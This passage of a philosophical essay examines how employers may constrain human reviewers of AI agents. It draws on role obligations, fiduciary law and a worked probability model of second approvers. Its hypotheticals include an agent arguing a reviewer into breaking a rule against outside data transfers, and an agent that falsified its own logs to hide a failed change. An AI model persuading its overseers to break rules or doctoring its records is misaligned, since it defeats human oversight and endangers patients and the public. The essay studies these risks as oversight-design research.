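Kennedy also stressed that a breath test reveals almost nothing about a worker except alcohol use. Tolland's chats could reveal her doubts, her bad jokes and her opinion of her manager. Monitoring them therefore needs a stronger justification than a breath test, or tight limits on who reads the chats and why. Requiring a second approver needs much less justification because it doesn't invade anyone's privacy.

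### The nuclear comparison

Kennedy compared train crews to people with routine access to dangerous nuclear facilities. The US Department of Energy runs the Human Reliability Program for some workers of that kind, under 10 CFR Part 712. The program covers jobs that give access to nuclear explosive devices and certain nuclear materials. Workers must renew their certification every year, based on a supervisor's review, a medical assessment that includes their psychological condition, and a security review. They also take random drug and alcohol tests. When a supervisor has reason to think a worker is no longer reliable, the worker must leave those duties while officials investigate.

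This is a close precedent for removing Tolland from duty after signs of influence. The programme looks for anything that might impair a worker's judgement or reliability, not only drink and drugs. It also treats immediate removal as a precaution, not a finding against the worker. A company could do the same for its reviewers by moving Tolland to other work on full pay while someone examines her recent approvals.

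But nobody has an established way to diagnose undue influence by a model, as doctors do for alcohol dependence or a psychotic illness, so Tolland's employer would have to rely on what she does. Several approvals that she cannot explain, or that contradict the logs, would be a fair reason to take her off reviewing for a while. A change of mind would not be a fair reason, because good reviewers change their minds too. A vague impression that she has become fond of the agent would be an even worse reason, since a manager could use it to remove anyone inconvenient.

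### Keeping evidence from jurors

Train crews and nuclear workers face checks on their bodies and conduct, while limits on contact with the model restrict which arguments an overseer may hear. Similarly, judges have long kept some relevant evidence from juries, such as hearsay or a defendant's earlier convictions, because jurors might give it too much weight and reach the wrong verdict. The philosopher Alvin Goldman used this example in a 1991 paper that began the modern debate about epistemic paternalism.

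In *What's Epistemic about Epistemic Paternalism?*, Jackson doubts that this interference with the jurors' inquiry is for the sake of their own beliefs, though it looks that way. A judge may care whether the jurors believe the truth, but much of the judge's motive is to convict the guilty and free the innocent. Jackson imagines a strange case in which false beliefs would lead jurors to the right verdicts. The judge would then probably lose the motive to correct those beliefs, which suggests that the jurors' understanding isn't the main purpose.

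Jackson concludes that if epistemic paternalism means acting *only* for the good of someone's beliefs, it hardly ever happens, and the jury rules are not an example. Limits on Tolland's contact with the agent are not an example either, because her employer wants her beliefs about a transfer to be accurate so that patients aren't hurt. A looser definition that counts any interference done partly for the sake of a person's beliefs would include both the jury rules and the contact limits, but their main justification would still be protecting defendants and patients.

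On Jackson's account, controlling the order in which someone receives evidence can also interfere with their inquiry. Making Tolland record her own view before she reads the agent's justification is therefore an interference, even though she eventually sees everything. It interferes much less than a ban would, and is correspondingly easier to justify.

The comparison with juries supports only a limited power to filter arguments. Simpson (2022), in *Norms of Inquiry, Student-Led Learning, and Epistemic Paternalism*, accepts that controlling evidence can be justified in trials and similar fact-finding, where everyone knows the question in advance. Open-ended inquiry is harder to manage from outside, because each answer can raise new questions and nobody can be sure which information will matter. In Simpson's example, someone hides an unreliable book about the Vietnam War from a library visitor,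 who might have become interested in a side topic on which the book was useful.

Tolland's work has elements of both. She faces a narrow question, whether a transfer should go ahead, but looking into it may lead her to a failing backup, a badly configured account or an attack in progress. The agent maintains the system and may be the first to notice any of these. Simpson also worries that people with bad motives will try to take over any mechanism for controlling information. A company that decides which arguments reach its reviewers could use that power to hide safety problems it would rather not fix.

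Someone has to look at a piece of evidence before deciding to exclude it, and may be swayed by it. Jury trials partly solve this problem by having the judge rule on the evidence and the jury decide whether the defendant is guilty. Tolland's employer could divide the work the same way. An engineer with no power to approve anything could read the agent's justification, pick out the claims that people can check, such as a backup failure on a given night, and pass them to Tolland with the results of the checks. The agent might still influence which claims the engineer passed on, but it would also have to get a bad request past Tolland, who would not have read the agent's own words.

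### How much a second approver helps

A safeguard meant to protect others is justified only if it works and its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Mill warned against assuming that harm to others always justifies interference by society. The second approver is a good test case because we can use simple arithmetic to show how much its value depends on how the company sets it up.

Suppose each reviewer has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous request when the agent makes a persuasive case for it. If two reviewers must both approve and their errors are independent, they would let through 10% of 10%, or 1%, of such requests.

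Their errors are unlikely to be independent. The two may have had the same training, read the same justification and trust each other's judgement. If *p* is each reviewer's chance of error and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both fail is:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

The first term is the chance that both fail if their errors are independent, and the second is the extra risk if their errors are correlated. With *p* at 0.1 and a correlation of 0.5, the result is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%. The table gives results for other correlations, again with invented figures.

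| Correlation between errors | Dangerous requests that both approve | Reduction compared with one reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | None |

If the correlation is 0.5, an agent that has fooled Tolland has a 55% chance of having fooled her colleague too. The second approver still prevents almost half the bad approvals, but a company that assumed the two approvers were independent would underestimate the remaining risk by a factor of more than five.

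Each reviewer's error rate may also rise above 10%, because reviewers who know that someone else will check a request may look at it less carefully. If it rose to 15% and the correlation stayed at 0.5, both would fail about 8.6% of the time. The company would then be paying a second reviewer for only a slight improvement on the 10% error rate of one reviewer working alone.

The employer can reduce the correlation by keeping Tolland's decision from her colleague until the colleague has decided, by giving the colleague the raw logs instead of the agent's justification, and by choosing a colleague with different training. These measures matter to the ethical argument as well as to the engineering, because Tolland gives up the power to approve alone whether or not the second check is any good. If the colleague merely signs whatever she signs, patients gain almost nothing that could justify the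 restriction.

Requiring two approvals also blocks more sound requests. Suppose each reviewer wrongly refuses 5% of them. At least one of the two reviewers would refuse 9.75% of sound requests if their errors were independent, and about 7.4% if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. The delay would hardly matter for a routine change to a staff directory. But if the hospital's backup really is failing and the agent has asked to copy the records before they are lost, a wrong refusal could hurt the patients the safeguard is supposed to protect.

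### When protection harms the public

This problem is more serious with a ban on contact, because the overseer may never learn what she missed. An employer that justifies a ban by the public's interests has to count the harm it causes as well as the harm it prevents. If a ban prevented one leak but caused two hospitals to lose records because reviewers never heard urgent warnings, concern for patients would be a reason to lift it.

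Nobody has the figures to make that comparison for AI overseers, so the employer has to choose the least restrictive available safeguard that works. If the worry is that the agent's eloquence will sway Tolland, she could record her own view before reading the agent's case, and a colleague who hasn't read that case could check her view. Both measures let a true warning reach her. A complete ban would be easier to defend if those measures had failed, and if the company had set up another way for urgent facts to reach someone who can act on them.

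Limits on off-duty use are the hardest to justify in this way. Tolland's holiday planning could hurt a patient only if months of friendly use at home made her trust the model more, that trust carried over into her reviews, and it led her to approve something dangerous that her colleague also missed. Each step is possible, but none of the experiments on AI influence measured the whole chain. Until one does, the risk from her use at home looks more like the remote harm that Mill thought society should tolerate. Her employer could reasonably warn her about the risk and keep checking the quality of her reviews without telling her which chatbot she may use at home.

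## How a professional role creates duties

The danger to patients gives Ruth Tolland's employer a reason to restrict her, but it does not show that she has a duty to cooperate. Her neighbour would also endanger patients if he got hold of her approval button, but he has no duty to read an agent's log. Tolland has that duty because she is the reviewer. If a reviewer's duties include guarding against the agent's influence, many of the safeguards only enforce a duty she already has, and it is harder to object that they take away her liberty.

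### Signing on

The philosopher Michael Hardimon gave an influential account of the duties that come with roles in a 1994 article, *Role Obligations*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations*, he defines a role as a set of rights and duties that an institution specifies and organises around a social function. On his account, the role's function determines what a role obligation requires, and the role itself makes the obligation binding.

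Tolland's function is to stop the agent's dangerous actions before they reach a hospital. If she cannot do that without reading the log, she has a duty to read it, even if the staff manual doesn't mention it. If someone asks why she must, "because I'm the reviewer" is a complete answer. She does not have to show that reading this log this morning will do more good than anything else she could do.

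Hardimon argued that what he called the standard view gives a distorted picture of role obligations and of morality in general. On that view, people acquire the duties of a job by signing on for it, while the supposed duties of roles that nobody signs on for are extremely doubtful. According to an abstract of the article on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, he considered role obligations central to morality but denied that they cover everything a person ought to do or are always easy to identify.

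Hardimon thought the standard view left out something vital, even for jobs that people sign on for. Signing a contract does not explain why a conscientious reviewer treats the duties of the job as her own. One explanation, from *Identification, Meaning, and the Normativity of Social Roles* (2011), is that people who identify with a role find meaning and self-determination in it, and so have a weighty reason to do what it requires. That may be true of Tolland, who has worked in computer security for twelve years. But a colleague who is only there for the salary has just as much of a duty to read the logs, so identification cannot be the whole basis of that duty.

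Hardimon added that a role people do not choose, such as sister or citizen, creates duties only if it is reflectively acceptable, meaning that someone who stepped back and thought about it would judge it meaningful, rational or good. This condition excludes the role of concentration camp commandant, so a commandant had no moral duty to do what his superiors expected of him.

One objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that the imagined acceptance doesn't explain the duties, because what matters is whether the role is good. Even a good role may not be enough to create a duty. Suppose some neighbours start a reading group, declare everyone on the west side of town a member and decide that members must attend. The group is harmless and might do people good, but a resident who stays at home has not broken any obligation.

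Tolland applied for her job, so her duties do not depend on Hardimon's condition in the way a sister's might. That condition is still a good test of how an employer has designed the role. On reflection, she could accept the job of checking an agent that maintains hospital software, but could hardly accept one that consists of approving 900 requests a day so that the company has someone to blame when one goes wrong.

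In *External Justifications and Institutional Roles*, Simmons (2000) argues against Hardimon that the standard view, suitably restated, is true. In its simplest form, the view is that people have only the institutional duties they have freely promised or contracted to perform. On this view, duties that an institution simply imposes have no moral force.

The dispute makes little difference to most of Tolland's duties, since she did accept the job (how freely is a separate question). It matters more for duties that nobody had thought of when she accepted. Suppose the agent could only produce lists of proposed changes when she joined, and a later version writes persuasive essays. If the function of the role fixes its duties, her duties grew when the agent changed. Someone who thinks all such duties come from free agreement has to point to an agreement, most likely her original acceptance of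 an open-ended job. By agreeing to review the agent, she agreed to whatever reviewing it properly turns out to involve, though not to everything her employer might later find convenient.

### Power over people who cannot check

Duties may also come from the position a role puts someone in. In *Morality and Role Obligations*, Moreau gives the example of an army officer who alone knows the plan, the terrain and the state of the enemy, and whose soldiers have to obey her. Because they depend on her, she owes their safety more care than a stranger would. She has this duty even if the army is unfair or its cause unjust, and she cannot hand it to a bystander who is better placed to carry it out.

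Patients depend on Tolland in a similar way. They cannot see the agent's request, do not know it exists and could not stop it if they did. Their dependence gives her a reason, independent of her contract, to guard her judgement. It is also the starting point for the idea that she owes patients a kind of loyalty.

Moreau treats role obligations as part of general morality. Some roles make a vague general duty precise, as a tax system does by setting how much citizens must contribute towards helping others. Others create new duties, like the officer's. But an institution cannot create a moral obligation just by announcing one. At a minimum, both the required act and the practice of binding someone to do it must respect everyone's life as equally valuable, including that of the person bound. So an employer cannot work out what Tolland owes by considering only what would make patients safest.

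### A convincing argument for breaking the rules

Suppose that late one evening the agent asks to copy patient records to an outside server because the hospital's backup is failing. The company's rules forbid reviewers to approve such transfers. The agent argues that the records will be gone by morning. Tolland questions it for half an hour and finds its case convincing.

What a professional should do depends on how their role changes the reasons they may act on. In *Balancing, Shielding, Filtering*, Russell (2025) compares three models of this change and tests them on several cases, including that of Linda Keen, a nuclear regulator.

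In November 2007, a reactor at Chalk River in Ontario shut down for routine maintenance. Inspectors found that its cooling pumps lacked emergency generators that could survive an earthquake, and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, which Keen led, kept it closed. But the reactor was one of a handful in the world that made isotopes for medical scans and cancer treatment, and hospitals soon began to run short. Ministers pressed Keen to let it reopen. She refused, estimating the risk of a major failure at one in a thousand, when the limit in international standards was one in a million.

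Parliament then voted unanimously to restart the reactor, and the government later removed Keen from her post. She never disputed Parliament's right to overrule her. She held that the commission had no authority to consider the isotope shortage, but that elected representatives could weigh it against nuclear safety. Russell assumes for the sake of argument that Parliament weighed the two correctly, and still thinks Keen was right to refuse.

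On the *balancing* model, she was wrong. A role adds to the reasons a person already has, and the person should do whatever all the reasons together favour. The philosopher David Luban, who defends a version of this model, thinks people should weigh the good they could do by breaking a role obligation against the damage to the institution's mission. By that test, Tolland should probably approve the transfer, because one exception would hardly ruin the company's system of review, while losing the records could harm thousands of people.

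The agent supplied most of the reasons for the transfer. A defender of balancing can fairly reply that Tolland should also weigh the chance that the agent has misled her, and that she will refuse if she gives this enough weight. But she would have to estimate that chance herself after listening to the agent's case for half an hour, and the agent can dispute her estimate too. A rule against such transfers is therefore most useful when she feels sure that it should not apply.

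At the other extreme, the *shielding* model holds that a legitimate role has its own moral code, and that reasons from outside the code do not apply to someone acting in the role. Michael Quinlan, a senior British civil servant, illustrated the idea with the question of whether the prime minister is doing a good job. A cabinet minister must say yes, an opposition spokesman must say no, and a civil servant must decline to answer. On this model, Tolland refuses the transfer and has nothing further to consider unless her job description tells her to warn the hospital.

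This would make her very hard to persuade, but also dangerous to have on duty in a real emergency. Few people accept the model without exceptions. Quinlan himself held that people in every role must be honest and avoid gratuitous harm, and Russell points out that a complete shield excludes those requirements.

Russell prefers the *filtering* model, in which a role excludes some reasons and lets others through. The model draws on the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea of an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. Raz imagines a soldier whose commander orders him to take a tradesman's van. A friend gives him good reasons to disobey, and he replies that it is not for him to decide what is best. The order excludes his friend's reasons, but an order to torture the van's owner would not exclude the reasons against torture.

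On this model, Tolland may not approve the transfer just because it would be best overall. But nothing excludes her reason to protect the patients in other ways. She should refuse, call the hospital's engineers about the backup and wake the manager who has authority to make exceptions. This is close to what Keen did when she left the isotope question to Parliament.

The comparison also shows that Tolland's company has to make sure she can reach someone who can weigh the reasons she has set aside. Russell allows that the judgement on Keen might be different if Parliament had been unable to act quickly. Similarly, the case for sticking to the rule becomes much weaker if nobody at Tolland's company or the hospital answers the telephone at night.

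An important difference between the two cases is how much is set aside. Keen set aside a whole subject, the supply of isotopes, though nobody doubted that the shortage was real. Tolland cannot do the same with the state of the backup, because a reviewer should care whether records are about to disappear. She should instead set aside the agent's own claim that the backup has failed. Once a hospital engineer confirms the failure, the manager can rely on that fact, even though the agent reported it first.

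The filter also has to be mandatory. Russell distinguishes roles that require people to set reasons aside from roles that only permit it. A lobbyist, for example, may choose how much to care about the harm his client's product does. If the rules only permitted Tolland to disregard the agent's plea for an exception, the agent could argue that she should consider it this time.

None of this would make Tolland comfortable. Russell also discusses two American lawyers, Frank Armani and Francis Belge, whose client told them in 1973 where he had hidden the bodies of two murdered teenagers. They kept his secret for months while the victims' parents asked them for news. Russell finds the case hard but is inclined to think they had to keep it. Armani was miserable throughout. Raz thought people typically feel a peculiar unease when they have to exclude a strong reason. Tolland may go on feeling that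 the agent was right, but that does not show she should have approved.

### What a role cannot excuse

In *Ethics for Adversaries*, the philosopher Arthur Applbaum (2000) argues that a role cannot ordinarily make it morally permissible to do what would otherwise be wrong. He is mainly concerned with lawyers, politicians and business people who deceive or harm others and say that their job requires it.

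One way professionals defend their acts is to describe them differently. A lawyer who deliberately misleads a jury calls it zealous advocacy, and a company that breaks a promise calls it the nonperformance of a contract. Applbaum replies that the old description still applies. The lawyer is advocating and also deceiving people, and the victims can still object to the deception.

Agreeing to take on a role cannot create a duty to wrong somebody, since a promise to do so has no moral force. Reeves (2010), in *Do Judges Have an Obligation to Enforce the Law?*, applies similar reasoning to judges, who usually take office voluntarily and swear to uphold the law. He concludes that they still have to consider whether enforcing a particular law would be a serious wrong.

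Applbaum uses the example of Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, who served Louis XVI and then each faction of the French Revolution, often executing his former employers. A course handout, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 26: Applbaum, "Professional Detachment"*, presents the argument as a debate between Sanson and a critic. Sanson says that if he executed only the people he personally thought deserved it, he would be a murderer and no longer an executioner. The critic answers that he is asking Sanson only to refuse some of the executions the courts order, not to kill people they have spared.

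Most of Tolland's duties are compatible with the critic's position in that exchange. Her role requires her to read logs, refuse requests and admit to doubts, all of which anyone may do. It doesn't permit her to deceive or injure anyone. Russell notes that Applbaum accepts that a role can make a permissible act obligatory, so even a sceptic about professional permissions can agree that Tolland has these duties.

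The agreement has limits, because a refusal can also do harm. If the records vanish overnight, pointing to the rules will not undo the loss. Applbaum rejects the idea that people in a role can filter out such reasons, and he asks anyone who defends a division of moral labour to explain how the separate parts add up to a good result. In giving that explanation, Keen could point to Parliament, but Tolland needs to be able to point to a manager who can be reached by phone.

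His argument about descriptions is more awkward for her employer than for her. Calling a fake request a "resilience exercise" doesn't change the fact that the company is deceiving her, and calling the reading of her messages "quality assurance" doesn't make it any less an act of reading them. The company may have good reasons for both, but it has to defend them as deception and as reading her messages as well.

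### When the role itself is badly designed

Some rules defeat the purpose of the role they belong to. In *Role Obligations to Alter Role Obligations*, Collins distinguishes the *fundamental* demands of a role, which follow from the organisation's basic purpose, from the *imposed* demands that managers and colleagues make. A financial adviser at a bank has a fundamental duty to give customers sound advice, but her managers may press her to sell them risky investments. Her fundamental duty then creates a *derived* demand, specific to that situation, to challenge the pressure. As part of her job, she might complain to her superiors or, in a more extreme case, expose the practice publicly.

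The same reasoning applies to an overseer. If Tolland's manager sets a target of 900 approvals a day, meeting it would stop her from catching dangerous requests, so she has a duty as a reviewer to object. She should also object to a safeguard that makes her worse at the work, such as a ban on contact with the agent, if the ban keeps urgent warnings from everyone who could act on them.

This argument is risky because the agent could make it too. It might tell Tolland that her true role is to protect patients, that the rule against outside transfers is now putting them in danger, and that a good reviewer would therefore break it. Collins allows for some disobedience. In one of her examples, a legislator should defy the party's instructions because they contradict its own manifesto. But she leaves open what form a challenge should take, since that depends on the values at stake. For an overseer,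 one concern is that the system under review may have shaped her view of the rule. She can guard against that by taking her objection to other people. If the rule is as harmful as she thinks, she should be able to convince a colleague who has not been talking to the agent.

### Duties to disclose influence and step aside

As a reviewer, Tolland is not permitted to approve a transfer because she thinks the rules on hospital data are absurdly strict, though as a citizen she may hold that view, say so at dinner and vote accordingly, even if the model on her home computer talked her into it. Narrowing the reasons she may act on as a reviewer restricts how she uses a power that belongs to the role, but leaves her free to believe that the agent is right. This partly answers the complaint that safeguards treat her as unable to think for herself.

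Her role also gives her a duty to disclose the agent's influence on her. Hospitals treat her approval as an independent check on the agent. If she has begun to rely mainly on the agent's explanations to understand requests, the hospitals have less protection than they think, and she should tell someone who can correct the problem.

But people can only disclose what they notice, and few of the analysts in Anthropic's experiment mentioned the agent when they explained their choices. A duty to report "undue influence" would therefore miss many of the cases that matter, and it would be unfair to blame Tolland for failing to report something she could not detect. It makes more sense to ask her to report events, such as reversing her recorded view after reading the agent's case, approving something she now finds hard to explain, or continuing a conversation long after she had the facts she needed.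 None of these proves that anything went wrong, but a colleague could investigate each of them.

The duty to step aside follows from the same function. A judge who owns shares in a company should not try a case against it, even if she is confident she could be fair. Tolland should likewise hand over a request when there is good reason to doubt her independence. Unlike the judge, who can look up her shareholdings, Tolland has no record of what has influenced her, so her duty must include taking a colleague's doubts seriously even when she does not share them. It does not require her to hand over a request every time the agent makes a good point, or she would soon have nothing left to review.

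Tolland may still have responsibilities after she hands over a request. Moreau argues that a role obligation can leave some duties in place even when other considerations override it. An officer who rightly decides to stop fighting in an unjust war must at least lead her soldiers to safety and explain her decision. Similarly, if Tolland steps aside, she should tell her replacement what she has recently approved and which approvals deserve a second look.

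### From a duty to a right to enforce it

All this concerns what Tolland ought to do, and her employer needs a further argument before it may make her do it. For example, a surgeon has a duty to her patients to sleep before a long operation. If she arrives exhausted, the hospital may stop her from operating, but it may not put a camera in her bedroom to check that she sleeps.

Reeves draws a related distinction between a state's right to enforce a law and its citizens' moral duty to obey it. A state can have the right without its citizens having the duty, so an argument for one does not establish the other. Similarly, an employer who starts from Tolland's duty still has to establish a right to enforce it. The employer has to show that somebody may enforce the duty, that the employer is the right party to do so, and that the particular method is acceptable.

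The further justification an employer needs for a safeguard depends on what the safeguard takes from Tolland. She has the power to approve requests only because the company gave it to her for a purpose. If she can no longer serve that purpose, she has little claim to keep the power, so her duty to be fit for the role is almost enough to justify removing her from reviewing. She still has a claim to a fair hearing and to her pay. Requiring a second approver is even easier to justify because it only changes the terms on which she shares that power.

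Monitoring and manipulation tests need more justification. The company did not give Tolland her privacy or her claim not to be deceived, so it cannot withdraw them the way it can withdraw her authority to approve. It might justify reading her chats with the agent by showing that no less intrusive method would reveal a pattern of influence. Her duty to resist influence would not be enough to justify this, because she could have that duty and fulfil it perfectly with nobody watching.

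### The same model at home

Limits on off-duty use are the hardest to justify with this argument. Some roles clearly affect private life. For example, a train driver who starts work at six in the morning has a duty not to drink at four. So we can't dismiss these limits just by saying that Tolland stops being a reviewer when she goes home.

However, the driver's duty is only to arrive sober. If he drinks on Friday night and next works on Monday, the railway has no grounds for complaint. People know roughly how long alcohol's effects last, but there is no similar evidence about the effects of planning a holiday with a model, so the function of Tolland's role cannot yet support a duty to avoid the model at home. It supports a more modest duty to watch for any effect on her reviews and to change her habits if she finds one. How she does that is largely up to her. Hardimon thought that part of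 doing a job well is finding a way to carry out its responsibilities that suits you as a person. One reviewer might give up the model altogether, while another might keep using it for recipes but stop confiding in it.

Some restrictions apply at home but are about the work. The company may forbid Tolland from pasting a pending request into the public version of the model, or from asking it whether her colleagues are being too cautious about a transfer. Those conversations are about her decision as a reviewer wherever she has them, just as a juror who talks about the trial over dinner is still discussing the trial.

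A ban on talking to the AI model about novels is different, and none of the three models of role morality gives it much support. On the balancing model, the overseer's job gives her one reason to be careful at home, which she may weigh against her other reasons. The shielding and filtering models concern what people may consider when acting in their roles. Keen could not let the isotope shortage affect her ruling, but that did not give anyone the authority to decide what she read about it at the weekend.

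Enforcing the ban would also require the company to inspect Tolland's personal accounts or devices, where it might find questions about her health, a quarrel with her sister or an application for another job. If the company never checked, it would be relying on her honesty. A warning and a duty to report any effect on her work would then achieve much the same with less intrusion.

If researchers showed that using a model heavily at home makes reviewers markedly worse at refusing that model's requests, Tolland might have a real duty to use it less. She might also have a legitimate complaint about that duty. Moreau argues that people can object to an obligation that truly binds them, for example because an institution has distributed its burdens unfairly. In *Objectionable Obligations*, Moreau develops this idea for cases where an injustice helps to create the duty, so that fulfilling it may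 prolong the injustice but neglecting it would be wrong.

Tolland could be in a milder version of that position. Her employer might be able to remove most of the risk by using a different model for the hospital work or by paying for a properly independent second approver. If it did neither and told her to change how she spends her evenings, she might have to comply for the patients' sake. She could still fairly insist that the company pay for the second approver.

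## Fiduciary duty and the people an overseer serves

The patients whose records Ruth Tolland guards depend on her judgement and have no way to check it. Trustees, company directors and lawyers hold similar power over other people, and courts have developed rules over centuries to stop them from misusing it. Those rules bind honest people as well as dishonest ones, which suggests a reply to the complaint that safeguards insult Tolland. It is less clear that the rules apply to her, because she works for a company and not for the patients.

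### Power, dependence and loyalty

*A Theory of Fiduciary Liability* (Miller, 2011) defines a fiduciary relationship as one in which one party has discretionary power over another's significant practical interests. "Discretionary" means the holder has to judge how to use the power, as a trustee does when investing a child's inheritance.

Miller draws this definition from Canadian cases, above all *Galambos v Perez* (2009). Perez kept the books for a law firm. As the firm ran short of money, she advanced it about $200,000 of her own, mostly without telling Galambos, the lawyer who ran it. The firm went bankrupt, and she sued Galambos for breach of fiduciary duty. The Supreme Court of Canada rejected the claim because she had never given him any power over her money. The vulnerability that matters is the kind the relationship itself creates, when one person's interests come to depend on how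 another uses a power, so one person's weakness is not enough to make another person a fiduciary.

The Court also required an undertaking, stated or implied, to use the power in the other person's interests, so a person does not become a fiduciary just because someone expects their loyalty.

"Power" here could mean access to a person's interests, influence over the person or authority over the person. Miller argues that only authority makes someone a fiduciary. Authority makes an otherwise wrongful act rightful, as a patient's consent does for surgery. A hospital cleaner with a key to the records room has access to patients' secrets but no authority to decide how they are used.

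A fiduciary's main duty is loyalty, which means using their power for the beneficiary and not for themselves or a third party. *The Public Trust* (Endicott 2018) discusses the legal scholar Peter Birks's account of this duty as the most demanding of three levels of concern for others in private law. The lowest is a duty not to harm someone, the next is a duty to make someone better off, and the highest is a duty to do so while taking nothing for oneself. But the standard varies. In a later article, Miller notes that some fiduciaries must avoid every unauthorised conflict of interest, while courts judge others by how their conduct affected the beneficiary.

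Fiduciaries also owe a duty of care, which requires them to work with reasonable attention and skill. This duty is less distinctive of fiduciaries, since drivers also owe care to strangers. Perez's complaint was really that Galambos had supervised her carelessly, and the Court found that this did not breach a recognised fiduciary duty.

If the agent tricks Tolland into approving a bad transfer, she may have been careless, but she has not been disloyal. Her loyalty would be in doubt if she had grown fond of the agent and approved its requests because she wanted it to succeed.

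### The lease of Romford Market

In the 1720s a child named Keech inherited the lease of Romford Market, near London, and a trustee named Sandford looked after it. Before the lease ran out, Sandford asked the landlord to renew it for the child. The landlord refused but was willing to let Sandford have the lease himself, and Sandford took it. Keech sued him for the profits.

In *Keech v Sandford* (1726), the Lord Chancellor, Lord King, ordered the trustee, Sandford, to hand over both the lease and the profits. King did not accuse Sandford of fraud, and there was clear proof that the landlord had refused to renew the lease for the child beneficiary. King admitted it might seem hard that the trustee was "the only person of all mankind who might not have the lease". But he expected that few beneficiaries would ever get a renewal if trustees could keep the lease whenever a landlord refused one.

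Lawyers call this a prophylactic rule. It binds every holder of a position, honest or not, because individual failures are hard to detect. In *Whelpdale v Cookson* (1747), a trustee bought trust land at a public sale through another person, who made the best bid. Lord Hardwicke would not let the purchase stand. He said it did not matter that nobody could prove fraud, because a trustee has the power to conceal it. In *Ex parte James* (1803), Lord Eldon ruled out such purchases "however honest the circumstances", because in most cases no court could find out the truth.

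King would have made the same order against any trustee, so Sandford could not complain that King had called him a thief. Similarly, a rule that every reviewer needs a second approver implies nothing about Tolland's character. Sandford could not take a lease that any of his neighbours could have taken, because he was a trustee. Tolland's role can likewise explain why she has less freedom than her neighbour, who may argue with the model all night, a difference the objector thought odd.

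A critic could fairly say the rule insults reviewers as a group if the company limited their contact with the agent but let the executives who can overrule them chat with it freely. A rule that covers everyone with power over an approval is based on a view about people in general. Lord Herschell gave such a reason for the rule against conflicts of interest in 1896, saying that, "human nature being what it is", fiduciaries may follow their interests instead of their duty.

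This reply does not work for every safeguard. Removing Tolland from duty after signs of influence is a judgement on her, even if the company fixes the signs in advance and applies them to everyone. The company has to justify that judgement with evidence about her own approvals.

The comparison with Sandford is also weaker for limits on contact. The rule in *Keech* deprived a trustee of a profit without harming the child, since the landlord had already refused to renew the lease for the child, whereas a ban on talking to the agent could deprive patients of a true warning. Prophylactic reasoning is therefore strongest for safeguards that mainly burden the overseer or the company, such as keeping a log of every chat or making reviewers record a view before they read the agent's case.

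The beneficiaries, not the fiduciary, can waive the rule. Hardwicke would have accepted the land purchase if most of the creditors it affected had agreed. By that reasoning, neither Tolland's nor her manager's confidence that she can handle the agent is a reason to exempt her.

### Whether an overseer is a fiduciary

Some overseers come close to being fiduciaries in law. A doctor who checks an AI tool's reading of her own patient's scan already owes that patient a doctor's loyalty. Endicott argues that this loyalty does not depend on who pays the doctor, so public health service doctors owe it just as private doctors do. He also holds that officials owe fiduciary duties to the public agencies they serve. An official who oversees software for assessing benefit claims would owe loyalty to the benefits agency, though on Endicott's view the claimants are not beneficiaries as Keech was.

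Tolland is further from the standard cases. Agents are conventionally treated as fiduciaries of their principals, and she approves actions in her employer's name, so the law would most readily recognise a duty of loyalty to the company. She has something like authority over the patients' interests, because her approval permits a transfer that would otherwise be a breach, but she has given the patients no undertaking. The Court in *Galambos* accepted that professional norms can imply one, but reviewing AI agents is too new a job to have many settled norms. Unless such norms develop, a court would probably find that she owes patients at most an ordinary duty of care.

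### Public office as a trust

A more ambitious theory holds that public office is a fiduciary relationship. If it is, people who guard the public against dangerous AI systems might owe the public loyalty too. The idea is old. Cicero compared governing to a trustee's work, and John Locke called legislative power "a fiduciary power to act for certain ends". Criddle, Fox-Decent and colleagues describe in *Fiduciary Government* how scholars largely neglected the idea in the twentieth century until the Australian jurist Paul Finn and others took it up again in the 1990s.

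Evan Fox-Decent is a leading defender of the view that the state is a fiduciary. In *The Fiduciary Constitution of Human Rights*, Fox-Decent and Criddle (2009) argue that a state has a fiduciary duty to provide equal security under the rule of law to everyone subject to its power, whether or not they are citizens. The duty arises because the state has assumed powers that nobody can resist.

Critics ask who the beneficiaries are. A legislator might owe loyalty to her voters, her whole state, the nation or future generations, and she cannot do what is best for each of several million people. Seth Davis argues that the theory either restates old puzzles about government or constrains officials too tightly. Kate Jackson, in *Public and Private Fiduciaries*, considers it risky to apply fiduciary law directly to political office but accepts that rules against self-dealing suit both public and private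 roles.

Endicott objects that officials serve a community rather than a set of private beneficiaries. In his example, people who work at a public museum must put their private interests aside, but the museum need not put aside its own, because its interest is the public's. He would say simply that officials hold public power for the public good.

Criddle and Fox-Decent reply to the problem of divided loyalty by pointing to doctors and lawyers. They argue that these professionals have a *dual commission* to serve both the client and certain public purposes, and that the public purposes limit what they may do for the client. A lawyer must advocate for her client, for example, but may not forge evidence. On this account, these professionals owe fair and reasonable regard to both the client and the public purposes instead of undivided loyalty.

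A private overseer does not fit the theory in its original form. Tolland's employer has no irresistible power over anyone. Like a chemical plant, it could endanger a whole city without having authority over any resident. The dual commission is a closer match, but Criddle and Fox-Decent have licensed professionals in mind, and Tolland needs no licence.

*Fiduciary Governance* extends the definition of a fiduciary to people with discretionary power to pursue an abstract purpose that concerns others, even if they have no particular beneficiary. Fox-Decent has similarly written that fidelity to such a purpose is more fundamental than loyalty to particular people. Suppose a statute or a company's charter gave a reviewer the power to block releases for the sake of public safety. She would meet this wider definition, and she would owe her loyalty to that purpose even when her manager preferred another.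 A reviewer whose power comes only from a job description that her manager can rewrite would have a much weaker claim to be a fiduciary of the public.

An overseer can still owe the public a great deal without being its fiduciary. Philosophers distinguish special obligations from natural duties, which everyone owes to everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone in a bar who knows that the stranger in the next seat has a poisoned drink. He must warn her because she is a person in danger, not because of any special tie between them. His seat and his knowledge only put him in a position to help. Tolland's job may likewise put her in a position to help people who have never heard of her employer.

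### When the employer wants a release

Suppose Tolland's employer wants to sell a new version of the agent to water companies and needs her approval. She finds that the agent twice altered its own logs during testing to hide a failed change. She concludes that it could switch off safety controls at a treatment plant before anyone noticed. Her manager thinks the fault is minor. A competitor will launch on Monday, and the reviewers' bonuses depend on shipping this quarter.

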